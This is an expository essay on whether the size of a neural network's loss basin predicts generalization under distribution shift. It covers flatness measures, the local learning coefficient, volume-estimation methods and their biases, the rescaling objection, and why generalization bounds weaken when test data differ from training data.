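# Does the volume of a solution basin predict out-of-distribution generalization in deep networks?

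## What a solution basin is and what it is supposed to predict

Training a neural network means searching for values of its adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make it fit a set of examples. In a large network, many different settings fit the examples equally well. Each lies in a basin, a region where the parameters can change without making the fit much worse, and some basins are wider than others. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether a basin's size predicts how well the network will do on examples outside the training set. Most of their work tests networks on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. It is a separate question whether basin size predicts performance in the harder case where the new examples come from somewhere else, such as sketches instead of photographs or objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

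### A network with three parameters

Take a network that has to tell circles from squares and receives two numbers for each picture. The first, x₁, is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The second, x₂, is +1 for red and −1 for blue. A hidden unit adds the two with weights w₁ and w₂, and an output weight v multiplies the sum:

output = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

The right output is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. In the training set every circle happens to be red and every square blue. The training loss measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. With squared error it comes to

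L = (v(w₁ + w₂) − 1)²

The parameter space is the set of all triples (w₁, w₂, v), so it has three dimensions, while a modern network's has millions or more. Every triple with v(w₁ + w₂) = 1 is a solution with zero loss. The output depends only on shape at (1, 0, 1) and only on colour at (0, 1, 1). Both networks fit the training set perfectly, but the first gives a blue circle +1 and the second gives it −1. A third solution, (2, 0, ½), computes the same function as (1, 0, 1), because doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next cancels out. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes this rescaling as a problem for most measures of flatness.

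The basin of a solution is the connected region around it where the training loss stays below a chosen threshold, and basin volume is the size of that region. One can measure size by weighting all points equally, or by weighting each point by its probability under the distribution that initializes the network. As the parameters move away from a solution, the loss rises slowly if the solution is flat and fast if it is sharp. For example, adding 0.1 to v raises the loss to 0.01 at the parameter setting (1, 0, 1) and to 0.04 at (2, 0, ½), although the two settings are otherwise the same network.

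Flatness and volume are related, and in high dimensions a difference in width produces a much larger difference in volume. A basin twice as wide along each of n parameters has 2ⁿ times the volume. However, a basin can be steep in a few directions and wide in all the others, in which case it is sharp by a measure based on the steepest direction but still has a large volume.

The shape solution and the colour solution lie in the same basin, because the training loss stays at zero along the line (1 − t, t, 1) that connects them from t = 0 to t = 1. Partly for this reason, studies usually measure only part of the basin. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the region that straight lines from the solution can reach before the loss crosses the threshold. Measuring only this region doesn't help to distinguish the shape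 solution from the colour solution here. Swapping w₁ and w₂ leaves the training loss unchanged, so any measure that treats the two weights alike gives both solutions the same sharpness and volume.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) defines a basin of attraction as a set of starting points from which training ends at a given kind of solution. The loss at those points may be high, so a basin of attraction is different from a low-loss region. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly steps downhill on the loss. In the small network, it always changes w₁ and w₂ by equal amounts, so their difference stays the same. Training with small steps from (5, 4, 1), where the loss is 64, ends near (4.9, 3.9, 0.11). There w₁ is still the larger weight, so shape decides the sign of the output when shape and colour conflict. The starting point is therefore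 in the basin of attraction of solutions that favour shape, although it is far outside the low-loss region. Usage varies. Scherlis and Belrose reserve "basin" for the region that flows to low loss and call the low-loss region itself a neighbourhood.

### Test data and shifted data

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data. For example, a random tenth of a dataset held out for testing is in-distribution. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), or shifted, so OOD covers very different situations.

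The mildest distribution shift is usually corruption of the inputs. *FlatNAS* (2024), a study of automated network design, tests on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the standard CIFAR-10 image collection with 15 kinds of distortion, including noise. The distortions don't change which objects the images show.

A new domain changes how every image looks. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) uses several datasets, including PACS, which contains seven classes, such as dog and horse, in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. A network might train on three styles and be tested on the fourth.

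A shift can also break a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the shift. In the small network, colour stops predicting the label once blue circles appear. Scimeca and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes ducks by the water behind them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of learning shortcuts. An ordinary test set doesn't expose the problem, because the shortcut works as well there as it did in training.

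### What studies try to predict

The simplest target is OOD error, the share of wrong answers on shifted data. Many studies, including the recent *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), instead use the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The gap and the error can rank networks in opposite ways. A network with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of 10 points. A network with 80% and 78% has a gap of only 2 points but makes more than twice as many mistakes on the test. The gap and the error are equal only for networks that fit the training data perfectly. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) uses "generalization gap" differently, to mean a difference in test accuracy between two ways of training.

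*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that OOD accuracy closely follows ID accuracy across a wide range of models and shifts, though less closely for some shifts, including certain corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Anything that predicts ID accuracy will therefore tend to predict OOD accuracy too. To test whether basin size predicts more than this, one can calculate the OOD error expected from a network's ID error and check whether basin size explains the difference between the expected and actual OOD error.

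Studies often compare a measure with a target using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the number of model pairs that the measure and the target rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose four models have the following values and, based on earlier models, the expected OOD error is four times the ID error.

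| Model | Sharpness | ID error | OOD error | Expected OOD error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| B | 2 | 7% | 30% | 28% | +2 |
| C | 3 | 6% | 23% | 24% | −1 |
| D | 4 | 10% | 41% | 40% | +1 |

Four models make six pairs. Sharpness and OOD error agree on five of them and disagree on B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Flatter solutions therefore tend to have lower OOD error in this example. But sharpness and the last column agree on three pairs and disagree on three, which gives τ = 0, so here sharpness doesn't help predict OOD error beyond what ID error already predicts. With only four models, τ would also reach 0.67 or more one time in six if the ordering were random.

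### Three claims that often run together

The oldest claim, the flat minima hypothesis, is that among solutions fitting the training data, flatter ones generalize better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space with small error and nearly identical network functions throughout. They measured it with a box whose sides show how far each weight can move before the outputs change noticeably. They argued that a weight that can lie anywhere in a wide interval takes few digits to specify, with one more bit for each halving of the interval, so a solution in a large box has a short description. Such a solution should overfit less according to the minimum description length principle, which favours models that need fewer bits. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks. They compared training on a tenth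 of the data at each step with training on 256 examples, and linked the large batches' weaker test results to sharper solutions.

The volume hypothesis tries to explain why training finds solutions that generalize well. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) added a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra examples, and showed that a network can fit its training data and still generalize badly. Two networks trained on photographs of house numbers both reached 100% training accuracy, but one had 97.1% test accuracy and the other 28.2%. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary training finds the first kind of solution because good solutions lie in much larger basins, which a search is far more likely to land in. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew parameters at random, without using gradients,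 until some setting fitted the training data. They reported test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent on small training sets, though others have since disputed this result.

The chance that a random draw lands on a given kind of solution depends on total volume, the combined size of all regions holding solutions of that kind. A thousand basins of size 1 together receive ten times as many random draws as one basin of size 100. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) distinguish their version of the hypothesis, which concerns the volume of well-generalizing solutions, from versions about the volume of basins with low training loss. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) likewise treats local flatness and the total volume belonging to a function as separate predictors.

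Solutions in larger basins are supposed to perform better on shifted data. In an early version of this claim, Cha and colleagues conjectured that flat solutions have a greater advantage over sharp ones when the test data come from a new domain, because the training and test losses then differ more.

This claim does not follow from the other two, even if both are true. Huang and colleagues state that their test data come from the training distribution, and Pakman and colleagues observe that "generalizing well" has no meaning until one specifies the test data. In a larger version of the circle-and-square network, colour solutions might be flatter than shape solutions and fill more of the space. Training would then usually find a colour solution. The network would classify red circles and blue squares perfectly, as the flat minima hypothesis and the volume hypothesis lead one to expect, but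 it would fail on blue circles. Scimeca and colleagues argue that simple solutions are abundant in parameter space, and that relying on them is often safe when test data resemble training data but may hurt when the simple feature no longer predicts the label.

### Why a flat solution might survive a shift

Solutions in wide basins might be expected to generalize better because each data set defines its own loss over parameter space, and a change of data shifts the loss surface slightly. After the shift, a solution at the bottom of a narrow basin may have a higher loss, while one in a wide basin is still near the bottom. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin et al., 2018) gives this explanation for ordinary training and test data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023)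 describes the same intuition for out-of-distribution data, then tests it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its training loss is ½hθ², where h is the curvature. If new data shift this loss curve sideways by s, the loss at the trained solution, θ = 0, rises from zero to ½hs². For s = 0.1, that is 0.005 when h = 1 and 0.5 when h = 100, so the same shift raises the loss a hundred times as much at the sharper solution.

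The calculation assumes that the valley keeps its shape and depth, and that it moves about as far for a flat solution as for a sharp one. Mild corruption of the inputs may come close to meeting these assumptions, but a shortcut that stops working violates them. On blue circles and red squares, the small network's loss is (v(w₁ − w₂) − 1)², which is 0 at the shape solution and 4 at the colour solution. The loss was constant along the line between these solutions in training, but now it rises steeply towards the colour solution. Cha and colleagues assume in their theory that one labelling rule holds in every domain, but that doesn't solve the problem. Shape is such a rule here, yet it could not be distinguished from colour using the training data.

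### What would confirm or refute the claim

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalization, from a weak one, that the least sharp models generalize well even if some sharp models do too. Both hypotheses can be restated for basin volume and out-of-distribution data. The small network is a counterexample to any universal law relating volume to generalization, since two of its solutions have equal volume but give opposite answers on blue circles. A statistical tendency could still hold in the networks people train in practice.

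Good evidence for such a tendency would come from networks of one architecture, trained on the same data and fitting it about equally well. Andriushchenko and colleagues require the first two conditions because a different architecture or training set means a different loss surface. Within such a group, larger basins would have to go with lower OOD error, and the link would have to remain after controlling for ID accuracy. It should also hold when the learning rate and other training settings are fixed, because those settings can affect both basin size and accuracy. An experiment that enlarged only the basin would be stronger evidence, though it is hard to see how to run one cleanly. The link would also have to hold across more than one kind of shift, since a measure that worked for noisy images but failed for shifts that break shortcuts would support only a narrower claim.

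Correlations near zero under these conditions would be evidence against the claim, and repeated findings that smaller basins do better would be stronger evidence against it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) already argues that sharper solutions can be more robust, because some useful functions need tight decision boundaries. A correlation that disappears after controlling for ID accuracy would not contradict the flat minima hypothesis, but it would not separately support the claim about shifted data.

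## How volume, sharpness and the learning coefficient are measured

Suppose training ends at a solution w* with loss L(w*). Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around w* in which the loss is less than ε above L(w*). Basin volume is V(ε) at one chosen ε, while the learning coefficient describes how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the parameters move a fixed distance from w*.

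### A bowl with curvature in every direction

A smooth loss is often roughly quadratic near a minimum. Its Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives, has one curvature (an eigenvalue) for each of d perpendicular directions, where d is the number of parameters. If the curvatures are h₁, …, h_d, then moving a distance xᵢ along each direction i raises the loss by about

½(h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + … + h_d x_d²)

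When every curvature is positive, the points where this sum is below ε fill an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/hᵢ) from its centre along direction i. The volume of an ellipsoid is the product of these half-widths times ω_d, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The product of the curvatures is the determinant of H, so

V(ε) = ω_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √det H

The volume grows as ε^(d/2) around every such solution, and only det H differs from one solution to the next.

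Sharpness measures use the same curvatures in other ways. Adding random normal noise with a small standard deviation ρ to every parameter raises the loss on average by ½ρ² times the trace of H, which is the sum of the curvatures. The worst step of length ρ follows the direction of greatest curvature and raises the loss by ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of H.

Volume and sharpness can therefore disagree even for exactly quadratic basins. A solution with curvatures 100 and 0.01 has a trace of about 100, while one with curvatures 2 and 2 has a trace of 4, so the first is much sharper, both on average and in its sharpest direction. But the first has a determinant of 1 and the second a determinant of 4, which gives the first twice the volume. For a given trace, the volume is smallest when all the curvatures are equal, so a low trace guarantees a fairly large volume, but a high trace doesn't imply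 a small one.

### The learning coefficient

The volume formula doesn't work when some curvature is zero, as is usually the case in neural networks, because det H is then zero. The three-parameter network for circles and squares has the loss (v(w₁ + w₂) − 1)², and its solutions form a surface. From any solution, the loss rises in only one of three perpendicular directions. Inside a small ball around the solution, the low-loss region is a slab whose thickness is proportional to √ε, so its volume shrinks as ε^(1/2) rather than ε^(3/2).

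Sumio Watanabe worked out the general rule in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a whole number that Lau and colleagues call the local multiplicity, and c is a constant. If the Hessian has full rank (no curvature is zero), then λ = d/2 and m = 1, as in the bowl formula. At a degenerate solution λ is lower, so less of the volume disappears as the threshold tightens. In the three-parameter network λ is ½ at every solution, so it doesn't distinguish the shape solution from the colour solution either.

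Flat directions are only one way to get a low λ. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has two parameters but λ = ¼. For the loss x²y², with x and y each between −1 and 1, the volume is 4√ε(1 − ½ log ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. Outside neural networks, Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, cite the example of fitting a mixture of two bell curves to data that come from a single one. The model has three parameters, but its λ is ¾ instead of 1.5.

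Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in bits. Describing a region of volume V takes about −log₂V bits, so halving an already small ε requires roughly λ more bits. This extends the description-length argument of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber to degenerate solutions. The definition uses the average loss over the whole data distribution, but in practice researchers substitute the training loss. Much of the interest in λ comes from Bayesian statistics, where λ/n is the leading term in the excess error on new data from the same distribution after training on n examples.

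### Two solutions that swap places

A lower λ means a larger volume only once ε is small enough. For example, with a single parameter x, solution A could have the loss x² and solution B the loss 10⁸x⁴. The loss of A is below ε when |x| < √ε, so its volume is 2ε^(1/2). The volume of B is 0.02ε^(1/4).

| Measure | A | B | Flatter or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature at the minimum | 2 | 0 | B |
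| Learning coefficient λ | ½ | ¼ | B |
| Rise in loss at distance 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | A |
| Volume at ε = 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.002 | A |
| Volume at ε = 10⁻¹² | 0.000002 | 0.00002 | B |

The two volumes are equal at ε = 10⁻⁸. A has the larger basin above that threshold and B below it. Sharpness similarly depends on the chosen distance, because B is flatter than A only within 0.0001 of the minimum.

As the threshold approaches zero, the constant c matters less than the exponent λ, as Lau and colleagues say. But at any fixed threshold, a large difference in c can outweigh a difference in λ, as it does here at 10⁻⁴. Studies of trained networks typically use thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1, and nobody knows in general whether those are small enough for λ to determine which basin has the larger volume.

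### Measuring volume along random directions

Huang and colleagues introduced the usual way to estimate basin volume. They draw a random direction and move along it from the solution until the loss reaches a cutoff, which they set at 0.1. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. One can think of the basin as a bundle of thin cones that meet at the solution, each with a volume proportional to r^d. The total volume is then

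V = ω_d × the average of r^d over all directions

Huang and colleagues estimated the average from 3,000 directions. Fan and colleagues used 500, and estimating a single volume took 50,000 passes over the dataset.

The method measures only the part of the basin that straight lines reach. Fan and colleagues argue that this local measurement may be more useful than measuring the whole basin, which may be infinite and within which test loss can vary widely.

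A much larger error comes from raising r to the power d. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate is almost certain to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions might have a half-width of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Its volume, leaving out the factor ω_d, is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A random direction points partly along every axis, so the narrow axes limit the radius to about 0.014. Raising that to the power 1,000 gives about 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰, which is 850 orders of magnitude too low. With the same mix of widths in 3.4 million dimensions, the size of an image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose measured, the estimate would be nearly 2.9 million orders of magnitude too low.

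Their general explanation is that the square of a typical radius is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which the narrow axes dominate, while the volume depends on the geometric mean. Extremely rare directions that lie almost entirely along the wide axes account for the missing volume, and no sample of practical size contains them. In the 1,000-dimensional example, even the longest of 3,000 radii would recover only a few dozen of the 850 missing orders of magnitude.

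The estimator nearly always errs by underestimating the volume. The chance of overestimating it by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so Scherlis and Belrose treat the estimate as a confident lower bound. For a single basin, a higher estimate is therefore a better one. The bound is less useful for comparing two networks. The size of the underestimate depends on how unevenly a basin's widths are spread, so two basins of equal volume can get very different estimates.

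Fan and colleagues add that a small basin may look large if one sampled direction follows a rare flat axis. They defend the method by arguing that the differences between their networks seem larger than the errors, and that 50 directions show the same trends as 500. This agreement rules out much of the sampling noise, but it would also appear if the method systematically underestimated volume.

### Repairing the volume estimate

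Scherlis and Belrose made three changes. The first, preconditioning, samples the wide directions more often. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that stretches it towards the flatter axes, then divide by a correction factor to keep the estimate right on average. For an exact ellipsoid, the ideal matrix is proportional to H^(−1/2), which turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, so every direction gives the exact volume.

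Calculating the full Hessian, H, takes too much computation for a large network, so they approximate its diagonal, for example with the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam training algorithm already stores. In a network with 4,810 parameters, the diagonal approximations gave much higher, and hence more accurate, estimates than the original method. They were surprised that the full Hessian barely improved on the original method. In larger networks, the estimates with preconditioning were several standard deviations above most of the original samples, too far for a bigger sample to match.

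The second change is to measure volume under the network's Gaussian initialization distribution, because uniform volume is often infinite. For example, some pixels are blank in every handwritten digit image that Scherlis and Belrose used for the measurement, so the weights attached to those pixels can change without limit. The Gaussian volume is finite and equals the probability that a randomly initialized network lands in the region.

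The third change replaces the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's output probabilities have moved from those of the original solution. Their standard cutoff is 0.01 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit). KL regions are more compact than low-loss regions, and the divergence is always zero at the original solution, even if training stopped short of a minimum. A KL region contains networks that behave alike on the chosen inputs, including in their mistakes, so it isn't a basin in the sense of low training loss. Its size also doesn't measure how those networks behave on other inputs. If the chosen inputs were only red circles and blue squares, the small network's shape solution and colour solution would count as identical.

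Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They suggest a slower check that estimates the volume from samples taken at a series of temperatures, using the kind of sampler that researchers already use for the learning coefficient.

### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the loss at random points near the solution. With n training examples, they sample parameters w with probability proportional to

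exp(−(n/log n) · L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the samples near w*, more tightly for larger γ. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n) × (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

Solutions A and B illustrate why this works. If γ is negligible and the loss is k·x^p, with p even, the formula gives exactly 1/p for any k. It therefore gives ½ for A and ¼ for B, and the factor 10⁸ cancels. For a bowl with d positive curvatures, each direction contributes ½, for a total of d/2.

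Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, SGLD moves the parameters slightly downhill on a random batch of examples, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, they ran chains of up to 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images, γ = 1 and, in most experiments, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷. They kept only the last tenth of each chain.

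The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out fully and λ̂ is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push λ̂ up or make the calculation diverge. Lau and colleagues monitor these errors with an acceptance probability borrowed from a related sampler, and recommend keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. The loss along the chain must also stop rising before averaging begins, since even a slow upward drift can make the estimator seriously underestimate λ̂'s target value.

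The estimate can be negative, although the true λ cannot, if w* isn't a minimum or if the chain moves to a place with lower loss. A larger γ keeps the chain near w*, but if γ is too large, the samples reflect the pull towards w* more than the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues kept the same settings within each set of ResNet experiments so that the estimates would be comparable, and removed negative and divergent runs by hand. They say such runs were too rare to change the curves.

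The best check on the accuracy of learning coefficient estimates uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step between them. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for the learning coefficient, λ, of these networks. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates followed the exact values closely. The formula gives the lowest λ among all the best solutions, while they measured λ at one randomly chosen solution, so the comparison assumes that these two values are close. They also note that using batches instead of the full dataset removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, but in a small nonlinear network, batches gave almost exactly the same results as a full-data sampler.

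The choice of sampler also matters. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several on deep linear networks and found that two adaptive variants of SGLD, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, performed best.

No such check exists for a network like ResNet-18, whose true λ is unknown, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates between similar models instead of relying on absolute values. Upper bounds offer a partial check, because an estimate above the bound must be wrong. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a range of smooth activation functions. These bounds match known exact values when the network has a single input, but can be above the true value when it has more.

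Takio and Suzuki compare two older estimators with one of their own, which had lower bias and variance in tests on simple statistical models. The theoretical error of all three falls slowly with more data, in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million would cut it by less than a third.

The samples may also lie well above the minimum. Rearranging the formula for λ̂ shows that their average excess loss is λ̂(log n)/n. Lau and colleagues found values of λ̂ around 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. That corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.18, which is higher than the cutoff Huang and colleagues used for volume. So λ is defined in the limit of tiny ε, but the estimate describes the loss surface well above that limit. Even at the same height, the two measures can rank solutions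 differently. With the same number of examples, the samples for solution B would have an average excess loss of about 0.00005. At that threshold A has about eight times the volume of B, but the estimator still correctly gives B the lower λ.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argued that most definitions of flatness are unsuited to explaining generalization, because one can change a solution's flatness without changing what the network does. Their main examples use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0) for an input z. As in the circle-and-square network, one can multiply the weights going into a ReLU by a positive number α and divide the weights coming out by α without changing the network's output.

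The smallest case is a network with two weights, a and b, and output b · max(ax, 0). If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss for positive a is (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) give the same function, but the trace of the Hessian is 4 at the first, about 200 at the second and about 20,000 at the third. Dinh and colleagues prove that this kind of rescaling can increase the trace and the top eigenvalue without limit, and that in deep, narrow networks it can increase many of the eigenvalues at once. Measuring sharpness within a fixed distance ρ has the same problem, because one can shrink the first layer until a step of length ρ is enough to set it to zero, which makes the output constant and the loss high.

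Uniform volume over the whole basin has the opposite defect, since it can be infinite for many solutions and therefore rank them all equal. In the two-weight network, the basin is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip has the same area between a = 1 and a = 10 as between a = 10 and a = 100, and the same again for every further tenfold increase in a, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is zero.

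They also consider arbitrary changes of coordinates. A suitable change can make almost any sharp minimum flat or any flat one sharp, so flatness is meaningful only for a specified parameterization.

The objection doesn't show that ordinary training produces badly rescaled solutions. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with a and b nearly equal never ends near (100, 0.01). Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima standard training finds, flatter ones have tended to generalize better.

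Adaptive sharpness addresses the rescaling problem by making each perturbation proportional to the size of the weight, so that a weight of 10 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, for small random perturbations, the trace of the Hessian is then replaced by a sum of its diagonal entries, each multiplied by the square of its weight. In the two-weight network, this sum is 4 at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01). They prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any multiplication of the individual weights that leaves the network's output unchanged. This covers the main rescalings in modern image networks and transformers, but not arbitrary changes of coordinates.

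Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer makes it more confident and lowers both the loss and the sharpness without changing the predicted classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute sharpness after dividing the outputs for each example by their standard deviation.

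Rescaling changes the random-direction estimate of volume only when the two layers have different numbers of weights. Dinh and colleagues calculate that rescaling multiplies volumes by α^(d₁−d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so the same factor applies to the region that Huang and colleagues measure. Fan and colleagues give an example with equal numbers of weights in which the volume stays the same. With 1,000 more weights in the first layer than in the second, setting α = 2 multiplies the volume by about 10³⁰¹. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each random direction to the size of the network's weights, which in effect measures volume in relative units. Huang and colleagues left open how to define volume correctly under rescaling.

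The initialization measure makes the volume finite but not invariant. If a and b have standard normal distributions, the probability density at (10, 0.1) is about 10²¹ times lower than at (1, 1). The whole basin contains both points, so its probability is the same whichever point we start from, but an estimate made only along straight lines from one point depends on which point we choose.

Of these measures, only the learning coefficient is unchanged by every smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove this by showing that such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can alter c but not λ. They note that the argument fails for V(ε) at any fixed ε. The learning coefficient is invariant because it omits c, which is also the reason A ranks above B at practical thresholds.

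The sampling estimator doesn't automatically have this property. Lau and colleagues rescaled small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same. But they had to set a preconditioning matrix by hand to match each rescaling. Without it, the sampler would have needed prohibitively small steps. In practice the matrix would have to be learned from the data, which they didn't test.

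### Why measured volumes shrink faster than λ implies

The slope of log V(ε) plotted against log ε should approach λ for small ε. Scherlis and Belrose found a slope consistent with d/2, the value for a bowl with curvature in every direction, when they plotted this for the language model Pythia 31M. They found a similar slope for their image classifier at cutoffs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Published estimates of the learning coefficient are consistently lower than d/2. For example, the estimate on MNIST is around 1,000, while d/2 is over 900,000.

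Scherlis and Belrose offer two possible reasons. The KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or the Gaussian measure may cut off the flat directions that would otherwise lower the slope. They propose testing the second reason by replacing the Gaussian measure with a quadratic penalty in the cost function, but don't report doing so.

The method could also produce this slope of d/2 in a degenerate network. A random direction almost always has some component along a curved direction, so for small ε the radius r along it is proportional to √ε, and r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2). In the three-parameter network, a fixed sample of random directions would give a slope of 1.5, although the true λ is ½. A measured slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't degenerate.

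## What theory says when test data differ from training data

Several theorems give reasons to expect a solution in a large basin to have low error on new examples. They assume that these examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and each proof has a specific step that fails when they come from a different one.

### Short descriptions and large regions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a solution in a large region takes few bits to describe. A short calculation shows why few bits should mean few errors. Suppose a network makes mistakes on a fraction e of the training distribution. The chance that it classifies n independent training examples correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). There are only 2ᵇ descriptions of b bits, so the chance that any network with such a description fits the training set despite an error rate above e is at most 2ᵇ exp(−en).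 Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for e gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that has a b-bit description and fits the training set perfectly has an error rate of at most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.2% for a description of 1,000 bits and 2.3% for 2,000 bits.

Multiplying 1 − e by itself n times assumes that e is the network's error rate on the training distribution. A network that fails only on blue circles is certain to fit a training set that has no blue circles. Even if its description is very short, it will be wrong about every blue circle in the shifted data.

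PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") put volume itself into the guarantee. They need a distribution over parameters that doesn't depend on the training data, and the initialization distribution will do. Let V be the probability that it assigns to a basin. One standard bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(ln(1/V) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

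Both averages are over networks drawn from the initialization distribution restricted to the basin. The bound holds for all basins at once, so we can choose the basin after training. With the same n and δ as before, the square-root term is 9.2 percentage points for V = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 6.5 points for V = e⁻⁵⁰⁰. A larger basin therefore gives a better guarantee, but it applies to a random network from the basin, and the trained network may do better or worse.

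The proof requires that the training error of any fixed network equal its true error on average, which holds only if the training examples come from the distribution that defines the true error.

Both guarantees still hold under a mild shift, but in weaker form. If no kind of example is more than r times as common in the shifted data as in training, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of r. But if blue circles make up 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the shifted data, r is at least 50, and at r = 50 an error bound of 1.2% becomes 60%. If blue circles occur only in the shifted data, no finite r exists. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) identifies this as a general weakness of existing bounds, which become loose and impossible to estimate when the two distributions cover different examples. It derives an alternative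 from optimal transport, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, and so remains defined when the two don't overlap.

### The free energy and the λ/n law

Watanabe's result concerns Bayesian prediction, which uses many networks at once. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over the parameters. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to parameters that made the data more probable. The prediction is the average over all networks, weighted by the posterior. If Lₙ(w) is the average negative log-probability that network w gives to the n training examples, the free energy is

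Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) dw

Let L be the lowest achievable loss. Networks whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, so it is roughly exp(−nL) times the basin volume V(ε) at ε = 1/n. Apart from logarithmic factors, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient. Taking the negative logarithm gives

Fₙ ≈ nL + λ log n

The Bayesian information criterion, a common formula for comparing statistical models, has d/2 in place of λ. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the criterion's derivation is invalid for neural networks.

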